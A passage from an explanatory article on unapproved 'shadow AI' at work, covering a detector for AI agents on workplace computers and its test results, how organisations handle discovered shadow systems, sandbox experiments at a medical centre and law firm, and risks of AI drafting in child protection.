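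To show how common the problem is, the NCSC cited Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, which reported that 71 percent of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells AI tools that employers can approve instead. The NCSC's advice would be sound even if the rate were half that, but it is cybersecurity advice and deals mainly with data, intellectual property and attackers. It is less useful to an employer whose staff put false statements into official files.

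A policy of never punishing anyone would also be hard to sustain, because employers need some response to a person who keeps uploading customers' records after several warnings. The NCSC's reasoning applies best to the first discovery, when the employer most needs to hear from other employees. West Midlands Police had less freedom to follow that reasoning because the watchdog took over the question of misconduct.

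### A detector tested on 24 programs

Canale and Soulis built a detector that checks a Windows computer every hour for AI agents. Its most important clue is a program that contacts a known AI service and also runs commands on the computer. It records which tool is present but not what the employee typed.

They tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. The synthetic agents left the same kinds of traces as real ones without doing useful work. The components were non-agent AI software, such as a script that contacts a model but cannot act on the answer. Three of the harmless workloads were "twins" that ran the same script as an agent but connected to an ordinary online service instead of an AI one. Most of the others were routine programming jobs.

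| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known product names only | 0 | 0 |
| Narrower rule based on behaviour | 9 | 4 |
| Broader rule based on behaviour | 10 | 4 |
| Canale and Soulis's detector | 12 | 0 |

A method counted as finding an agent if it did so in most of the five runs. The detector found two of the agents in only three runs, and it missed one agent altogether when the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights. It found the three components every time. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, which supports the argument that an agent's behaviour alone does not distinguish it from ordinary automation. An AI coding agent ran the whole experiment, and the detector at first traced one of the test programs back to that agent. The trace was correct, but the researchers had to rearrange the test to prevent it.

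Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the perfect score overstates the detector's accuracy. They had used some of the test programs to correct the detector's earlier mistakes, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. When they scanned an intermittently active agent at 40 random moments, the detector reported it 15 times. Nine harmless programs are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such programs would still flag none of the nine about one time in 13.

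A periodic check misses what happens between checks, and the detector depends on a catalogue of AI services and products that somebody must keep up to date. The researchers designed the detector for employees who aren't hiding anything. It also would not have flagged the Victorian report, the invented football match or the clerk's original sorting, in which people made bad use of output from a chatbot or assistant.

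### Informing users instead of blocking them

When the detector finds an agent, it leaves the program running but requires the user to acknowledge a notice about the employer's AI policy. Canale and Soulis give three reasons for not blocking the program. Blocking tends to push people towards devices and services that the employer can't see. Most of these users are acting in good faith and may only need to learn that a policy exists and which tools it allows. Employers also already have other software that can block programs, and the detector's findings could help them use it more precisely.

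The second reason is the most doubtful, because it conflicts with the survey evidence that many people know the policy and ignore it. The notice could work very well if most users of unapproved agents have never heard of the rule, but if most have already decided to break it, the notice will just remind them of it. The test can't settle the matter, because it ran on the workstation of one of the researchers and involved no other employees. The notice also returns after every scan until the agent is removed, even if the tool is approved, so people may learn to click it away.

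Monitoring also reduces employees' privacy, because an hourly record of when a tool is active gradually becomes a timeline of when a person works with it. In France, an employer with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the works council, which represents them, before it introduces a means of monitoring staff. Canale and Soulis also point out that clicking the notice is not legal consent, because an employee is rarely free to refuse.

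### What happens to a tool after discovery

Detection is useful only if the employer then makes a sensible decision about the tool. In the growth model of unapproved tools, an employer has to find a tool before it can deliberately remove it, but removal is only one option. Canale and Soulis cite an earlier study of 27 shadow systems, for which researchers interviewed 29 people involved with such systems at German and Swiss organisations in 2015 and 2016.

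The organisations phased out four of the 27 hidden systems without a replacement and replaced 11 with another system. They kept the other 12, transferring four to the IT department and leaving eight with the business unit that had created them. So in 23 cases, the organisation decided it still needed a system to do the job. The sample isn't representative, because the researchers asked interviewees for cases they considered critical or revealing, and people may remember important systems better.

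Systems that the organisations discontinued usually had technical faults as well as problems with people, such as dependence on one employee. A recycling company's subsidiary had hired a consultant to build a routing system for its trucks. The technology soon became outdated, the software supplier went bankrupt, and head office did not consider the task important enough to pay for a replacement. At a medium-sized bank, by contrast, a hidden system that delivered market data worked well and had many users, so the IT department took it over.

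Trust between the IT department and other staff was rare in these cases, but where it existed, replacement went more smoothly. An employee at an IT services company had built a planning database whose chaotic structure contributed to serious planning failures. The company asked the employee to help build the official replacement rather than treating them as a culprit, and so kept the knowledge that had gone into the first version.

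A chatbot habit is harder to take over than a database, because a way of working may be all there is to transfer. The housing office still has the same options. It could end the sorting and hire another clerk, replace it with software that puts every mention of gas at the top, or keep it under the office's control, provided someone reads the whole batch the same day. Each option requires the clerk to explain what she has been doing.

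### Useful experiments

The 27 systems suggest that improvisation often meets a real need, but they predate generative AI. Claims about the value of AI at work tend to be less careful. Microsoft estimates that AI saves UK employees about 12 billion hours a year, worth more than £207 billion. That would average around 350 hours for every worker in the country, including those in manual jobs, and the estimate covers both approved and unapproved tools.

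Better evidence comes from MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026), which describes a two-year field study of an academic medical centre and a corporate law firm. Both gave staff a sandbox, a secure environment for experiments, and encouraged them to develop uses that the whole organisation could adopt. The medical centre now has 141 such uses in operation, while the law firm has three and eventually lost more than 80 percent of the experts taking part.

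The researchers attribute the gap to support, having found no meaningful difference in the technology, the regulations or the suitability of the work. The medical centre ran continuing workshops, gave staff shared criteria for judging results, screened new uses for risk and counted the experiments towards promotion. At the law firm, staff received initial training and then did most of the extra work unnoticed. Two organisations are too few to isolate the cause, and rewarding AI projects may itself inflate their number. The count also doesn't measure how much time each use saved or whether patients were better off.

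The study shows that staff can devise uses of AI that their organisation wants to keep, and that an employer can invite them to do so openly. It does not show that shadow AI is good for an employer, because these employees had permission to experiment. The law firm's experience is a warning to employers who expect a sandbox to be enough, since people who stop contributing to the official programme may go back to experimenting alone.

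### Work that cannot bear experiments

A salesperson who tries a chatbot on an advertisement can discard a bad draft, and if nobody notices the fault, most of the harm falls on the company, whereas in child protection it falls on someone else. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that regulation often leaves responsibility for AI safety with individuals who are themselves the subjects of an experiment. The family in Victoria fits that description, because nobody asked the parents or the carer before the worker tried ChatGPT on their case, and a young child could not have agreed to it or spotted the mistake about the toy.

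A strict ban also has drawbacks for children. Turning notes into paragraphs takes time that workers could spend visiting families, so a safe drafting tool could greatly help an understaffed service. A service also has trouble learning whether a tool is safe if nobody there may use it.

The medical centre's example suggests a way to reduce that conflict, because its patients are vulnerable too. One of its projects aimed to make discharge summaries easier for patients to understand, and staff could test this in a sandbox and then put the result through risk screening. A child protection service could similarly let experienced workers use the tool to draft reports on invented families, plant details like the toy in the notes, and count how often the tool or the person checking it gets them wrong. Until it has such results, blocking AI tools for live cases seems justified, even though some staff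 could get around the block. Unlike a bad advertisement, which an employer can correct the next day, a mistaken report could send a child back to an unsafe home, where the child may be hurt before anyone rereads it.
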